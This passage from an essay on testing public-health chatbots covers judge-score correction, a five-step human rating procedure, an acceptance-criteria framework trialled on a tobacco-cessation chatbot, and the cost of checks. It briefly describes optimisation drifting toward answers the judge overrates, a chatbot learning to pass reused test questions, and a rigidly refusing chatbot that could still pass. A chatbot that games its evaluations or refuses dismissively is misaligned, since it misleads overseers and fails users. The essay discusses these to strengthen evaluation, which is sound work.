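The corrected average also doesn't identify which answers would fail. The agency in the example knows that about 3,000 of its 10,000 answers would fail with parents, but not whether those failures mainly affect one group. An equally precise figure for Spanish speakers would take another 323 ratings, minus any saved by using the judge in Spanish.

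The correction can also become outdated as training continues. In the training run without dropout by Yang, Guo and colleagues, the training judge's score was at first 29 points above the stronger judge's, and the gap later grew to 44. An agency that measured the 29-point gap, continued training, and then subtracted 29 from the final score of 72 would have reported 43, when the stronger judge's score was about 28. The stronger judge only stands in for people here, but the arithmetic would be the same with parents. Optimisation favours answers that the judge overrates, so an agency has to draw its sample from the version it intends to release.

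### A procedure for a health agency

An agency that runs a vaccine chatbot could combine these remedies as follows:

1. Choose a reference group for each quality. Clinicians judge facts and safety, parents judge tone and whether they know what to do next, and community health workers judge whether the advice is practical locally.
2. Set a pass mark for each criterion before anyone sees the results. The agency might require that no answer in the test delays urgent care and that 80% of parents say they know their next step. A kind tone then can't compensate for a dangerous answer.
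3. Keep a set of questions and human ratings away from everyone who tunes the chatbot. If developers use it to choose between prompts, it becomes one more proxy score.
4. Draw a new random sample of answers after every update, including updates to the judge, and have people rate them.
5. Monitor real use through complaints, abandoned conversations, vaccination bookings and a regular sample of conversations that people read.

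Published acceptance criteria already include parts of this. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* (King and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for public health chatbots that have already been through development and attempts to make them misbehave. A language model from a company other than the chatbot's writes 100 relevant questions and 50 off-topic ones, and experts remove the unrealistic ones. At least three experts then read every answer. The chatbot passes if the experts agree closely and no more than 5% of the answers draw objections from two or more of them. Any expert can halt the process over a serious safety concern. After a failure, the team revises the chatbot and normally writes new questions, because a chatbot could learn to pass the old ones.

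The researchers tried this at the University of Utah on a chatbot that helps people stop using tobacco. The English version passed, with objections to three of the 100 relevant answers and two of the 50 off-topic ones. In Spanish, the experts found only 68 of 100 answers acceptable, and they disagreed widely about which. Some of the chatbot's source documents were still in English, and the Spanish questions were machine translations. The team sent the Spanish version back for revision, which an agency that had tested only in English would have had no reason to do.

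The framework does well against the procedure above on pass marks fixed in advance, fresh questions and the safety veto, but poorly on the reference group. King and colleagues acknowledge that the framework includes no testing with the people the chatbot serves, and leave tone and cultural fit to separate user studies. They also note that a chatbot that keeps refusing in the same rigid way would pass, even though users might find it dismissive. All the faults count towards a single 5% limit, and the framework covers only the first release.

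The samples are also small for detecting rare dangers. Three objections in 100 answers are compatible with a true rate as high as 8.5%. A chatbot with a true rate of 8% would still pass the test on relevant questions about 18% of the time. If 150 answers contain no serious safety error, the true rate could still be 2%, or 200 in every 10,000 answers. King and colleagues describe their numbers as pragmatic starting points. An agency worried about rare dangers could have a judge screen far more answers and ask clinicians to read the ones it flags, along with a random sample of the rest.

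### The objection from cost and delay

Developers will object that these checks are too slow and expensive for software that changes every month. One round of the Utah test takes 450 expert readings per language. If each took two minutes, monthly updates in two languages would use 360 hours a year, about a fifth of a full-time post. Collecting 323 ratings from parents in each language every month, at an assumed five dollars each, would add about $39,000 a year. A judge whose scores correlated at 0.8 with parents' ratings would save about $25,000 of this, while one at 0.13 would save about $650.

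A large agency can afford these sums, but a small charity may not be able to. Charities could share a test set, though the more teams use it, the more likely someone is to tune a chatbot to it. They could also update less often, and the only drawback would be the delay.

Waiting for ratings can also do harm, because parents will meanwhile go on asking a general-purpose chatbot or a sister who blames the vaccine. If the current version gives a wrong dose, the agency should correct it the same day and check a sample of its answers afterwards. A change that makes the chatbot warmer or more persuasive can wait for the parents' ratings, because people may trust the new version more even when it is wrong.
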